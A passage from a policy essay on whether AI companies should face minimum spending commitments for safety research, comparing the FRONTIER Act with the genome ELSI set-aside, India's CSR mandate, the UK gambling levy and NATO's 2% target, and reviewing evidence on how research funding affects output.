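| OpenAI | Yes | The Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks |
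| Amazon | Yes | Tools for safeguards and safety evaluations |
| Scale AI | Yes | A test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction |
| Adobe | No | Research on fairness, which the scorers did not count as safety research |

A company that has published one test scores the same as a company with a large research programme. If Anthropic cut its safety compute by 90% and kept publishing a few papers, it would presumably keep its point.

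The question about "trust and safety" teams, which deal with misuse and other harms, comes closer to measuring budgets. A company had to show that it gave such a team enough resources and authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. But the scorers relied on evidence about authority, such as the inclusion of these teams' assessments in the process for launching a model, and didn't compare salaries or compute.

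Stating a sum did not guarantee a point either. OpenAI and Microsoft launched a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for it under the commitment to public education, because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its limits or effects. That is a reasonable way to judge education, but it means a company could spend another $2 million without raising its score.

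OpenAI's first place does not show that it kept its compute promise, which was separate from the White House commitments. The scoring period included the closure of the Superalignment team, but the researchers used only what companies published about themselves, not press reports or leaks, so Kahn's article could not affect OpenAI's score. This made the comparison fairer in one way, because journalists write far more about some companies than others, but it also let each company influence its own score by choosing what to disclose.

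A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. The study measures what companies can show in public, which only partly matches what they do. Seven of the commitments didn't require public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep the details of its security secret.

The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments or telling the public about progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as success and that companies report on them, for instance after six months. They also want companies to say what they changed because of a commitment. Without that information, nobody can separate the effect of a promise from work a company would have done anyway.

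### Spending in law

Companies face no penalty for breaking voluntary promises, so a legal duty might work better. The 2026 legal and political texts on the largest AI companies mostly require plans, tests and audits. For example, the White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no minimum share of compute for safety research, as Gan observed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drew up in July, would use AI developers' revenue and spending to set their duties. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Duties would be heavier for a "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The heaviest duties would apply above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of development spending.

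The bill counts training, security and evaluation as development spending, so money for safety tests counts towards the threshold just as money for a more capable model does. A company that spent $950 million on training and $50 million on safety evaluations would reach the $1 billion threshold and, if it also met the revenue test, become a large developer. The effect on incentives is probably small, because a company could avoid the threshold just as well by training less.

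The definition would be a useful starting point for a minimum commitment. It applies whether a company expenses a cost immediately or spreads it over several years, which removes one way to make a budget look smaller. A legislator would still have to separate safety research from the rest. At the $10 billion threshold, a 5 per cent minimum would come to $500 million over three years, or about $167 million a year.

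Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. These risks include certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. Complying would cost money, and a developer might have to pay for new research to satisfy the verifier, but these duties would not require a research budget of any particular size.

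A spending promise could still become binding through the clause that requires a large developer to comply with its own published plan. The plan covers the company's organisation as well as its technical methods, so a company that wrote a minimum share of compute for safety into it would probably have to keep to that minimum. The auditor would have a right to see the records needed to check. If OpenAI had made its 2023 promise in this form under such a law, an auditor could have asked for the team's compute figures within a year.

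The fine might be too small to change a very large company's behaviour. The limit is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of non-compliance could cost up to $365 million. That is just over half of the $684 million that Anthropic might earn by moving $100 million of compute from safety research to customers. The government could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which would probably worry it more than the fine.

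The bill would require a company to follow its plan, but the company could also change the plan to remove a voluntary minimum. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. For the largest developers, the verifier could object that the new plan was inadequate and recommend restoring the compute. A smaller company would only have to publish its justification.

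## Whether spending minimums raised spending in other fields

Spending minimums have been used for longer outside AI. The US genome programme, large Indian companies, British gambling firms and NATO governments have each had a minimum or target for spending on something they might otherwise neglect. Spending rose in all four cases, but in India some of the companies that had been giving the most cut back after the law set a figure.

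### The Human Genome Project's set-aside

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would go to research on the project's effects on society. One fear was that insurers and employers would turn away people whose genes showed a risk of disease. The NIH genome centre first spent 3 per cent of its budget on this research and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1991. Its partner, the Department of Energy, consistently spent 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum for the NIH centre.

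The centre's spending under this rule rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). By 2023 it was $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). That is 15 times the 1990 figure before adjusting for inflation, mostly because the genome budget grew. If Congress had fixed the minimum at $1.57 million instead, it would have been less than 0.4 per cent of the centre's $437 million budget for outside research in 2021.

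The money probably paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. Dolan and colleagues write that almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies existed before the programme. By September 1991 the programme had funded 25 grants and ten conferences, and scholars in the field have since produced thousands of articles and books. But two of the paper's three authors work at a centre the programme funds, so they have a reason to see it favourably.

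The programme's influence on policy is harder to measure. Supporters credit its research with helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The research also informed a government report used as evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended Myriad Genetics' claim to patent human genes. Nobody can say whether Congress and the court would have reached the same results without it. In 2005 the programme's advisers listed turning findings into policy as a persistent problem.

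The researchers also depended on the organisation whose work they studied. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the group advising the programme, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have some limits. An outside evaluation that year found the group's mandate too broad for any single body, and its remaining members resigned. Later advisory groups mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

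Andrews also reported that Watson had once joked about wanting a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is second-hand, but the risk is real for AI safety research, because a company could spend the full minimum every year and still steer the money away from questions that might delay its products. Similarly, Dolan and colleagues suspect that genetics research with no prospect of clinical use may have received low priority.

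### India's 2 per cent rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 per cent of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as education, health or environmental projects. The rule covers companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion rupees or a net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time). Spending in the normal course of business doesn't count.

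Enforcement was weak at first. Until 2021 a company could spend less than 2 per cent if it explained why. A company that did neither faced a penalty of less than $6,000 for a full year, though its officers could also be fined. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) found usable data for 53 of the 100 largest firms. About a third of the 53 spent 2 per cent or more in the first year, and nearly all the others gave an explanation. Some said they had not had time to find worthy causes, and an AI company that suddenly had to triple its safety budget could say the same.

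Since January 2021, companies have had to transfer any money they fail to spend (Conventus Law, 2021). The penalty for not transferring it is twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less, according to Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Policy changes to the corporate social responsibility mandate*. A company that owes 1 billion rupees would therefore pay a penalty of at most 1 per cent of that.

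Dharmapala and Khanna measured the law's effect on the largest firms by comparing what 55 of them spent in the year before it took effect and the year after. Rajgopal and Tantri's *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2023) followed a wider group of firms for five years before the change and five years after, according to Tantri's *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023).

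| Firms, by spending before the law | Share of profit before | Share of profit after |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmapala and Khanna: 45 large firms below 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Dharmapala and Khanna: 10 large firms at 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Rajgopal and Tantri: firms below 2% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Rajgopal and Tantri: firms above 2% | 10.8% | 3.6% |

Both studies found that low spenders gave more and high spenders gave less. In the sample of 55, the low spenders added 8.5 billion rupees and the high spenders cut 3.4 billion, which offset 40 per cent of that increase. Total spending still rose by 16 per cent, from 30.6 billion to 35.6 billion rupees.

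The high spenders might have cut back anyway after an unusually generous year. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by checking whether firms moved towards the old median of about 1 per cent or the new legal figure of 2 per cent. Firms that had been spending between 1 and 2 per cent raised their spending, whereas a return to the old median would have meant cutting it, and a large cluster of firms appeared at 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the law led firms to move towards 2 per cent from both above and below. But only ten firms started at or above 2 per cent, and the law covered every firm in the sample, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

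Rajgopal and Tantri had such a group, because some high spenders were too small for the law to cover. These firms also cut their spending sharply. The covered firms' spending fell further, by an extra amount equal to about 30 per cent of average spending before the law. That is a better estimate of the law's effect than the drop of two-thirds in the table.

Accounts of the same research disagree about total spending. Tantri reports an 82 per cent increase, but according to a summary from Columbia Business School, the total fell. The increase is more believable, because the summary's evidence is a 33 per cent fall among the companies that had been spending the most, which doesn't show how total spending changed.

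A company that gives voluntarily can use its generosity to impress customers and investors. Once every competitor has to give 2 per cent, giving 3 per cent no longer stands out much. The former high spenders raised their advertising by about 25 per cent after the law, apparently to make up for the lost publicity. An AI company that attracts staff and customers with its reputation for safety could react similarly to a legal minimum, by spending less on safety research and more on promotion.

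Among covered firms in general, Dharmapala and Khanna found that the proportion that advertised at all fell. Some firms may have moved promotional money into social projects that also improved their image. That would be close to relabelling, although the projects may still have done some good. One executive told a reporter that boards now asked "does it count as CSR" rather than what the company should do.

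Some companies avoided the rule by staying below the thresholds. India Water Portal's *Innovation in the face of CSR compliance* describes a study in which such companies spent more on research and development and then applied for more patents. That may have been good for India, but a similar rule for AI companies could encourage capability research, because spending more on it would lower the profit that determines whether the rule applies. Dharmapala and Khanna found no clear sign that firms kept their profits just below the threshold, though they could not rule it out with their data.

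Spending has kept growing since the rule became stricter. It rose from about 250 billion rupees in 2019–20 to 349 billion in 2023–24, according to an official answer reproduced by TaxGuru (2025). Higher profits could explain much of this, because the minimum rises with them. Some companies also spend more than the required 2 per cent. *CSRs Next act* (2025), a report by the consultancy Sattva, counts 765 companies that spent at least twice the required sum in 2023–24. They were less than 3 per cent of the 27,188 companies that reported spending that year, a total taken from The CSR Journal's *India Inc. Spent Rs 34908.75 crore on CSR in FY24*.

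### Britain's gambling levy

According to the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, British gambling firms' licences used to require them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but firms could choose the amount. A token payment could therefore satisfy the rule. Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* reports that firms usually contributed 0.1 per cent, paid through the charity GambleAware. The AI companies' White House commitment to advance safety research also set no amount.

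In April 2025 the UK government replaced gambling firms' voluntary contributions with a compulsory levy. The rate depends on the type of gambling, and a firm that doesn't pay loses its operating licence, according to Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, as the government's *Statutory gambling levy* states. Voluntary payments came to less than £10 million a year when the campaign group Gambling with Lives began its work, according to the group's *Statutory levy announced by the Government*.

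The true rise was probably much smaller than the twelvefold increase between these two figures. The figures are years apart, and the largest operators had already begun to give 1 per cent of their gross gambling yield (the stakes they keep after paying out winnings) through a separate arrangement. Part of the £120 million therefore replaced money that firms were already giving. The total also pays for prevention and treatment, so it is a poor guide to how much research the levy will fund.

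Public bodies now direct the money. In a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister responsible described it as the first "independent and sustainable funding" for this work. Independence may matter as much as the larger sum, because researchers who depend on a gambling firm's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that would hurt its sales. But the change also disrupted existing work. GambleAware, the leading charity in the field, announced it would close by March 2026, according to Dot Esports' *GambleAware to close as UK implements statutory levy*.

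Of the four cases, the levy is the best model for funding AI safety research done outside AI companies, though not for research that needs access to unreleased models.

### NATO's 2 per cent guideline

NATO defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. In 2014 only three members did, according to Defence Matters. After Russia annexed Crimea that year, the members' leaders formally pledged to reach 2 per cent by 2024. Most were still below it when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The first year in which all members reported reaching it was 2025, according to NATO (2026).

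According to NATO's annual report, defence spending by the European members and Canada rose by 106 per cent after inflation between 2014 and 2025. About a third of that increase came in 2025, when spending rose by 20 per cent. The guideline had not changed by the start of that year, but Donald Trump had returned to office, pressed members to spend more and hinted that the United States might leave the alliance.

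The differences between countries also suggest that fear of Russia mattered more than the guideline. Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, which all border Russia, spent between 3.4 and 4.3 per cent of GDP in 2025. Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania spent exactly 2 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. The guideline probably did little to raise spending in the countries that felt most threatened, but the more reluctant ones seem to have raised theirs only far enough to meet it.

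A published target also made political pressure easier, because anyone could see which governments fell short. They could see this because members report their spending under a shared definition. According to NATO, the definition excludes items such as civil defence and payments for war damage, so a government can't reach 2 per cent by counting them.

In 2025 NATO members adopted a new target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for broader defence and security. The 1.5 per cent seems much easier to meet by counting existing spending. An AI target that combined safety research with "trustworthy AI" in general would have the same weakness.

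### How the designs compare

| Case | Minimum | Compulsory? | Who controls the money | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome research | 5% of the budget for outside research | Yes, since 1993 | The genome institute | Congress sets the rule and the institute reports its spending |
| India | 2% of average profit | Partly at first, more strictly since 2021 | Each company's board | The government, using companies' yearly filings |
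| British gambling | A percentage that depends on the type of gambling | Yes, since 2025 | Public bodies | The Gambling Commission |
| NATO | 2% of GDP | No | Each government | NATO, using figures that governments report |

All four minimums are shares, so none of them shows how a fixed sum such as $2 million a year would work.

Compulsion seems to make the biggest difference to speed. The gambling levy raised its money within a year, whereas NATO members took 19 years from the first guideline to full compliance, and probably would not have complied without a war. India's rule falls between the two. It raised spending quickly even though companies could explain instead of paying, but Columbia Business School reports that 37 of the 100 largest companies were still below 2 per cent two years after it took effect.

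Who controls the money affects what it is spent on. The Ministry of Corporate Affairs (2026) told parliament that an Indian company's board plans, carries out and monitors its social spending. The board therefore has an incentive to choose projects that help the company. The genome institute also chose whom to fund, but it paid outside scholars, who could not easily pass off ordinary laboratory work as research on ethics. A gambling firm hands the money over, so it can neither pass off its ordinary work as something else nor choose who gets the funding.

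### Minimums as norms

A minimum tends to become the normal amount. Spending on the social effects of genetics stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of the relevant budget from 2018 to 2021, about 25 years after Congress set a 5 per cent minimum. In 1996 Troy Duster, who briefly led the advisory group, asked without effect why the split shouldn't be 50:50. The figure also spread abroad. In 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative gave 5 per cent of its budget to similar work, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes later gave 2 to 5 per cent.

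A minimum that also acts as a ceiling does little harm if everyone was spending less beforehand. The genome scholars had almost nothing before the set-aside, so it still left them much better off. It becomes a problem when some organisations already spend more than the minimum, as the ten large Indian firms did. On average, they cut about 70 per cent of their spending above the 2 per cent minimum.

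If Anthropic reacted the same way to a legal minimum of 5 per cent of research compute, its safety share would fall from 6 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. At its estimated rate of spending in early 2026, that would cut its safety research spending by about $85 million a year. Whether total safety spending rose would depend on the other companies. In India, low spenders' increases were two and a half times as large as high spenders' cuts. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta now spend well below 5 per cent, a minimum could raise the total despite cuts at Anthropic, but none of those three publishes its share.

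The Indian evidence therefore supports the rule described earlier, under which a company must spend the minimum or its own recent average, whichever is higher. It also supports setting the minimum above what the most generous company already spends. NATO's new target shows that members can raise a spending norm once they have all met it, though they did so under pressure from Russia and the United States.

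### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

An AI company that adopts a spending minimum alone could fall behind its competitors. The genome institute did not face this risk because it had no competitor that could overtake it by spending less on ethics, and gambling firms avoid it because they all pay the British levy on their British business. NATO members compete less with one another than AI companies do, and each gets some protection from its own army. Their voluntary target was therefore easier to meet than one for AI safety research would be, but it still failed for years.

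Money is also easier to reallocate than compute. An Indian company that gives a million rupees to a school loses a million rupees, whereas an AI company that gives chips to its safety team also loses the sales those chips could have generated. None of the four cases tested a minimum for a scarce resource such as compute.

AI safety research is also harder to identify. Auditors can usually tell a grant to a law professor from the purchase of a DNA sequencing machine, but they would have much more trouble deciding whether an experiment that makes a model both more honest and more useful counts as safety research.

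An AI minimum would also be hard to evaluate afterwards, because only about five companies do most of the leading AI research. Dharmapala and Khanna could see a cluster form at 2 per cent because they had dozens of firms to compare. They also needed a record of spending from before the law, which they had because India's securities regulator had required the 100 largest firms to disclose their social spending a year earlier. A government considering a minimum for AI companies could cheaply do the same by making them publish their safety spending for a year or two before it sets the figure.

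## How research output responds to funding in science generally

Minimum budget commitments in other fields mostly raised spending, but extra spending on AI safety lowers risk only if it pays for research that nobody would otherwise have done. The best evidence on how funding affects research output comes from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has kept records of successful and unsuccessful grant applications for decades. More funding there does produce more research, but often less than its supporters expect, because rejected applicants find other funders, part of a sudden increase goes to higher pay, and scientists rarely move far from the subject they know.

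### The funding line

Scientists with grants publish more than scientists without them, partly because funders choose people who were already productive. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and losers of a Russian grant competition in medicine and found that the grants did not increase the winners' number of articles or citations. Pooling these data with data from similar studies in the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small effect, which the author attributed to the young scientists already publishing often and their careers maturing anyway.

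Comparing each laboratory with its own earlier record controls for lasting differences in talent, but some bias can remain. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, which uses this method, acknowledges that NIH reviewers may be able to tell from an application that a laboratory is about to become more productive. In that case, the laboratory's output would have risen even without the grant.

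The NIH's own rules allow a better comparison. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the NIH awarded grants in the decades the study covers. A committee of specialists scored each application, and the NIH converted the score into a rank among the applications that committee had seen. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funded its applications in order of rank until its budget ran out. Applications just above the cutoff were hardly better than those just below it, so the two groups of scientists should have had similar prospects. If the funded scientists later published more, the grants were probably the reason.

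Some scientists below the line still got a grant, because institutes occasionally funded applications out of order and many applicants revised and resubmitted their proposals. Economists can correct for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in the chance of getting a grant. Suppose 80 per cent of the scientists just above the line and 30 per cent of those just below it eventually receive the grant, and the first group publishes half a paper more on average. Being above the line raised the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or one paper.

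This method measures only what happens near the funding line, so it is a good guide to the effects of a small budget increase, which would fund the next few applications on the list. It provides little evidence about doubling the budget, which would fund applications much further down.

### What one more grant adds

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied every application for an R01, the standard NIH research grant, from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7 per cent increase. The typical scientist near the funding cutoff would therefore have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

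Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that funders compete, so a scientist who loses an NIH grant often finds the money elsewhere. If so, comparing winners with rejected applicants understates how much research the money pays for. If half of the rejected scientists replaced the whole sum, a difference of one paper between the groups would mean that a funded project produces two more papers than an unfunded one. If four-fifths replaced it, the same difference would mean five more. Their result is therefore a better estimate of what an individual scientist gains from winning a grant than of how much research $1.7 million produces.

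When a foundation replaces the grant a rejected scientist would have received, it has less money for its next applicant, so the loss may fall on someone the study doesn't observe. For this reason, *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, treats the effect of a grant on one researcher and the effect of a change in total funding as different questions.

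A commitment of $2 million a year would pay for slightly more than one of these grants each year. It would add little to the work of a researcher whom another funder was ready to support, although that funder could then support someone else. It would add more to the work of a good researcher with no other source of funding. Such researchers may be more common in AI safety than in American biology, because AI safety has fewer large funders.

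Splitting research money into smaller grants may reduce its impact only a little. *Big Science vs. Little Science* compared Canadian researchers' grants with the later impact of their work, and found that differences in funding accounted for at most 28 per cent of the differences in impact. Part of that link may exist because better scientists win larger grants. Impact may stop falling once a grant is below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though the sample was too small to be sure. The study also cites earlier evidence that the productivity of NIH-funded researchers levels off above $700,000 a year. A budget of $2 million would support fewer than three laboratories at $700,000 each, or 40 small projects at $50,000 each. But the study's findings are averages across established sciences, and $50,000 would not pay for an experiment that requires training a large model.

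### Benefits outside the funded laboratory

Counting one scientist's papers doesn't measure how other people use the findings. Azoulay and colleagues measured some of that use by testing whether NIH funding led companies to take out more patents. They used data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and about 316,000 life-science patents from 1980 to 2012, three-quarters of which belonged to private companies.

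Azoulay and colleagues divided research into areas, each combining a disease, a scientific approach and a year, and looked for areas whose applications had been lucky near the funding line. Suppose two areas of cancer research each have five applications close to the line, and every grant is worth $2 million. Each area would get 2.5 grants on average, or $5 million. If one gets three and the other two, the first has a windfall of $1 million and the second a shortfall of $1 million. After adjusting for the applications' scores, they treated these differences as chance and checked which areas later produced more patents.

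An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two to three grants. This figure accounts for crowding out, because Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents that drew on similar research, including those that did not build on NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced what companies would have spent, that total would not have risen.

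About half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so a funder that looked for results only in that disease would have missed them. The same may happen with AI safety grants, since a method for detecting dishonest output could also help find ordinary errors or make a model more capable.

The patents also took a long time to appear. Within ten years, only a fifth of the grants made from 1980 to 1985 had produced research that a patent cited. For grants made from 1991 to 1995, the share was on course to reach nearly two-fifths. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had contributed research to a patent on an approved medicine. AI research moves faster than drug development, but a review of a new spending commitment after two or three years could still miss most of its benefits.

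### When extra money raises pay

Most research spending goes on pay, and scientists take years to train. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that much of any increase in government research spending therefore goes to people who already do research. Using American survey data on wages, he found that this spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending produces may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme expected to add 100 projects would add between 67 and 77.

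A hypothetical field has 100 researchers. Each costs $200,000 a year in pay and $100,000 in equipment and other expenses, so the field spends $30 million a year. A new funder doubles the budget to $60 million. The table shows how many researchers the field can afford at different levels of pay, assuming that the other costs per researcher stay the same and everyone does an equal amount of research.

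| Pay after the budget doubles | Cost per researcher | Researchers | Extra research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (no rise) | $300,000 | 200 | 100% |
| $250,000 | $350,000 | 171 | 71% |
| $300,000 | $400,000 | 150 | 50% |
| $400,000 | $500,000 | 120 | 20% |

Suppose a $30 million budget that employs 100 researchers is doubled, and their pay rises by a third as a result. Research grows by only half, because $10 million of the extra money goes to the original researchers for the work they were already doing, and the other $20 million pays for 50 new ones. If pay rose by about a sixth instead, an official who ignored wages would overestimate the extra research by 40 per cent, the middle of Goolsbee's range.

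The field may gain even less than this. If 20 of the 50 recruits previously did similar work for employers outside the programme, only 30 are new to the subject. Goolsbee found that higher pay reduces research at companies that receive no government money, because they have to match the new wages. A levy that pays for outside AI safety research could similarly make it more expensive for AI companies to keep their own safety staff.

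Higher pay is partly useful because, over time, it attracts students and people from other fields. Goolsbee's evidence is from the 1990s or earlier, and Freeman and Van Reenen point out in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that scientists have become more willing to move between countries, so a country can now recruit faster. Recruiting from abroad helps that country more than the world, since the scientists leave work elsewhere.

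A small fixed sum, such as $2 million to hire two researchers, hardly affects pay across a whole field. But if governments made every large AI company start spending a third of its research budget on safety at the same time, the companies would compete for the same few hundred people, and pay might rise by far more than 50%.

### Moving scientists to a new subject

A funder that cannot wait for new researchers to train could try to attract established ones from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the NIH asks for proposals on a particular topic and sets money aside for them. He found that persuading a scientist to work on even slightly different topics takes a substantial amount of expected funding.

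Myers's 2018 working paper estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, as summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies an ordinary budget of about $330,000 a year. At that price, a $2 million commitment would slightly change the direction of two biologists' research. The summary of the 2020 paper no longer gives the estimate, so it is best to treat it as a rough guide.

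The cost is high partly because an applicant can't count on winning. A scientist with a one-in-five chance of a $1 million grant may value the opportunity at about $200,000, and must weigh that against months of learning the subject and writing the proposal. Similarity to existing work therefore matters, and an American Economic Association note on the research reports that scientists responded far more to calls close to what they were already doing.

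The scientists who did apply were often good ones, and Myers concluded that their higher productivity may more than cover the extra cost of directing research towards a chosen topic. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he separated this from the effect of the grant itself by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Those who won published more than those who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

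A one-off AI safety grant to a physicist may therefore pay for a few useful papers without making her an AI safety researcher. To keep her in the field, the funder would probably have to renew the grant or help create a permanent post. It could also choose projects that need little retraining. The economists in the Alignment Project, for example, apply their existing methods to AI systems.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

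The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to identify a matching rise in output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine received a larger share of the country's basic research money without producing a larger share of its scientific articles.

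This evidence is weaker than a comparison around the funding line. Nobody knows how many papers American biologists would have published without the extra money, and a count of papers doesn't show whether their quality improved. Most scientists believed the doubling had sped up discovery. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude more cautiously that the same money would probably have produced more research if Congress had spread the increase over more years.

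Their figures for R01 grants to new projects show where some of the money went.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the total value of these grants roughly doubled, but their number rose by only 30 per cent because the average grant grew by 59 per cent. By 2006 the NIH was spending 72 per cent more on them than in 1997 but making only 4 per cent more grants. Inflation explains part of the growth in grant size, and a larger grant can pay for more research. The number of researchers also rose much less than the funding. During the doubling, the number of postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate but not yet a permanent job) in the biological sciences grew by 18 per cent, and the number of senior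 life-science faculty by 13 per cent.

The harm to careers came afterwards, when Congress almost stopped raising the budget. By 2007 the budget was worth 10.9 per cent less than in 2004, after adjusting for biomedical prices. The young people laboratories had hired during the boom now needed grants of their own. Scientists responded to the lower success rate by submitting more proposals, which took time from research and left fewer people free to review other proposals.

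A rapid expansion can cause this trouble even if the budget never falls. Freeman and Van Reenen use a formula that economists apply to investment in factories:

K<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t</sub> + (1 − δ)K<sub>t−1</sub>

Each year, a field must recruit enough researchers to replace those who leave and to supply any growth. If a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year, 50 recruits keep it steady. To double over five years in equal steps, it must recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, so almost two-thirds of the openings for newcomers disappear without any cuts. If the field takes 20 years to double, recruitment peaks at about 148 and falls back to 100, which is much easier for universities and students to plan for.

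Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption grows faster than the number of laboratories opened at once. If it grows with the square of that number, opening five at once causes 25 times as much disruption as opening one, while opening one a year for five years causes five times as much in total. They therefore recommend choosing a desired level of research and approaching it gradually.

AI safety funders are increasing their spending faster than the NIH did, partly because staff at Coefficient Giving think they may have only a few years in which the research can be useful. If they are right, a gradual increase could do more harm than the disruption caused by a rapid one, which is a trade-off medical research funders rarely face.

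### Interrupted and cancelled grants

Short gaps in funding also do damage. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose renewals were delayed. Over the two years around the delay, they cut monthly spending by an average of more than 20 per cent, a total reduction equal to about five months' normal spending. At the lowest point, they cut it by more than 90 per cent. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff, and laboratories with other grants cut less.

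This is good evidence that a multi-year commitment helps a research team, because a team that loses trained people can't get them back just because the money arrives later. It also suggests that a group with two modest grants ending in different years is safer than one with a single large grant.

In early 2025 the NIH unexpectedly ended 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, 2026). It froze another 1,534 grants between February and August (CIDRAP, *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*, 2026). The cuts disproportionately affected early-career researchers. Freeman and Van Reenen's argument suggests that this will harm research, since a young scientist has more years in which to use what she learns from a project. They also cite an earlier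 version of Jacob and Lefgren's study, in which a grant raised output more for younger scientists than for older ones.

The new studies measure who lost money, but it is too early to measure most of the lost research. The loss over five years will probably be far larger than the roughly 1,440 papers implied by Jacob and Lefgren's rate of one paper per $1.7 million. The rejected scientists they studied could turn to other funders, most of whose budgets were intact, but thousands of scientists who lose grants in the same few months have to compete for the same replacement money.

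CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026) reports that fewer scientists led NIH-funded projects in 2025, which is an early sign of lasting damage. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the emptied laboratory of Sean Eddy, a Harvard biologist who lost his funding. He estimates that the loss set his work back by a decade, and at 60 he doubts he can recover. He would like a younger scientist to take over the laboratory, but Harvard has stopped hiring. His case alone doesn't show how typical such losses are.

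Uncertainty about future funding can hold back research even when the current budget is mostly preserved. Congress rejected most of the cuts the president proposed for 2026, and courts blocked some of the administration's other measures. But the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns on such issues, says the people it spoke to still could not commit to long projects, partly because the president's next budget request would cut the NIH by 13 per cent and the National Science Foundation by 55 per cent.

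Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small "stabilization" payment to each research grant, which universities would save and use to support researchers when funding slows. They acknowledge it is hard to predict how well this would work. Under a commitment of $2 million a year, setting aside 5 per cent each year would build a $500,000 reserve in five years, enough to keep the funded researchers at work for about three months.

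## What funding has done to the output of AI safety research

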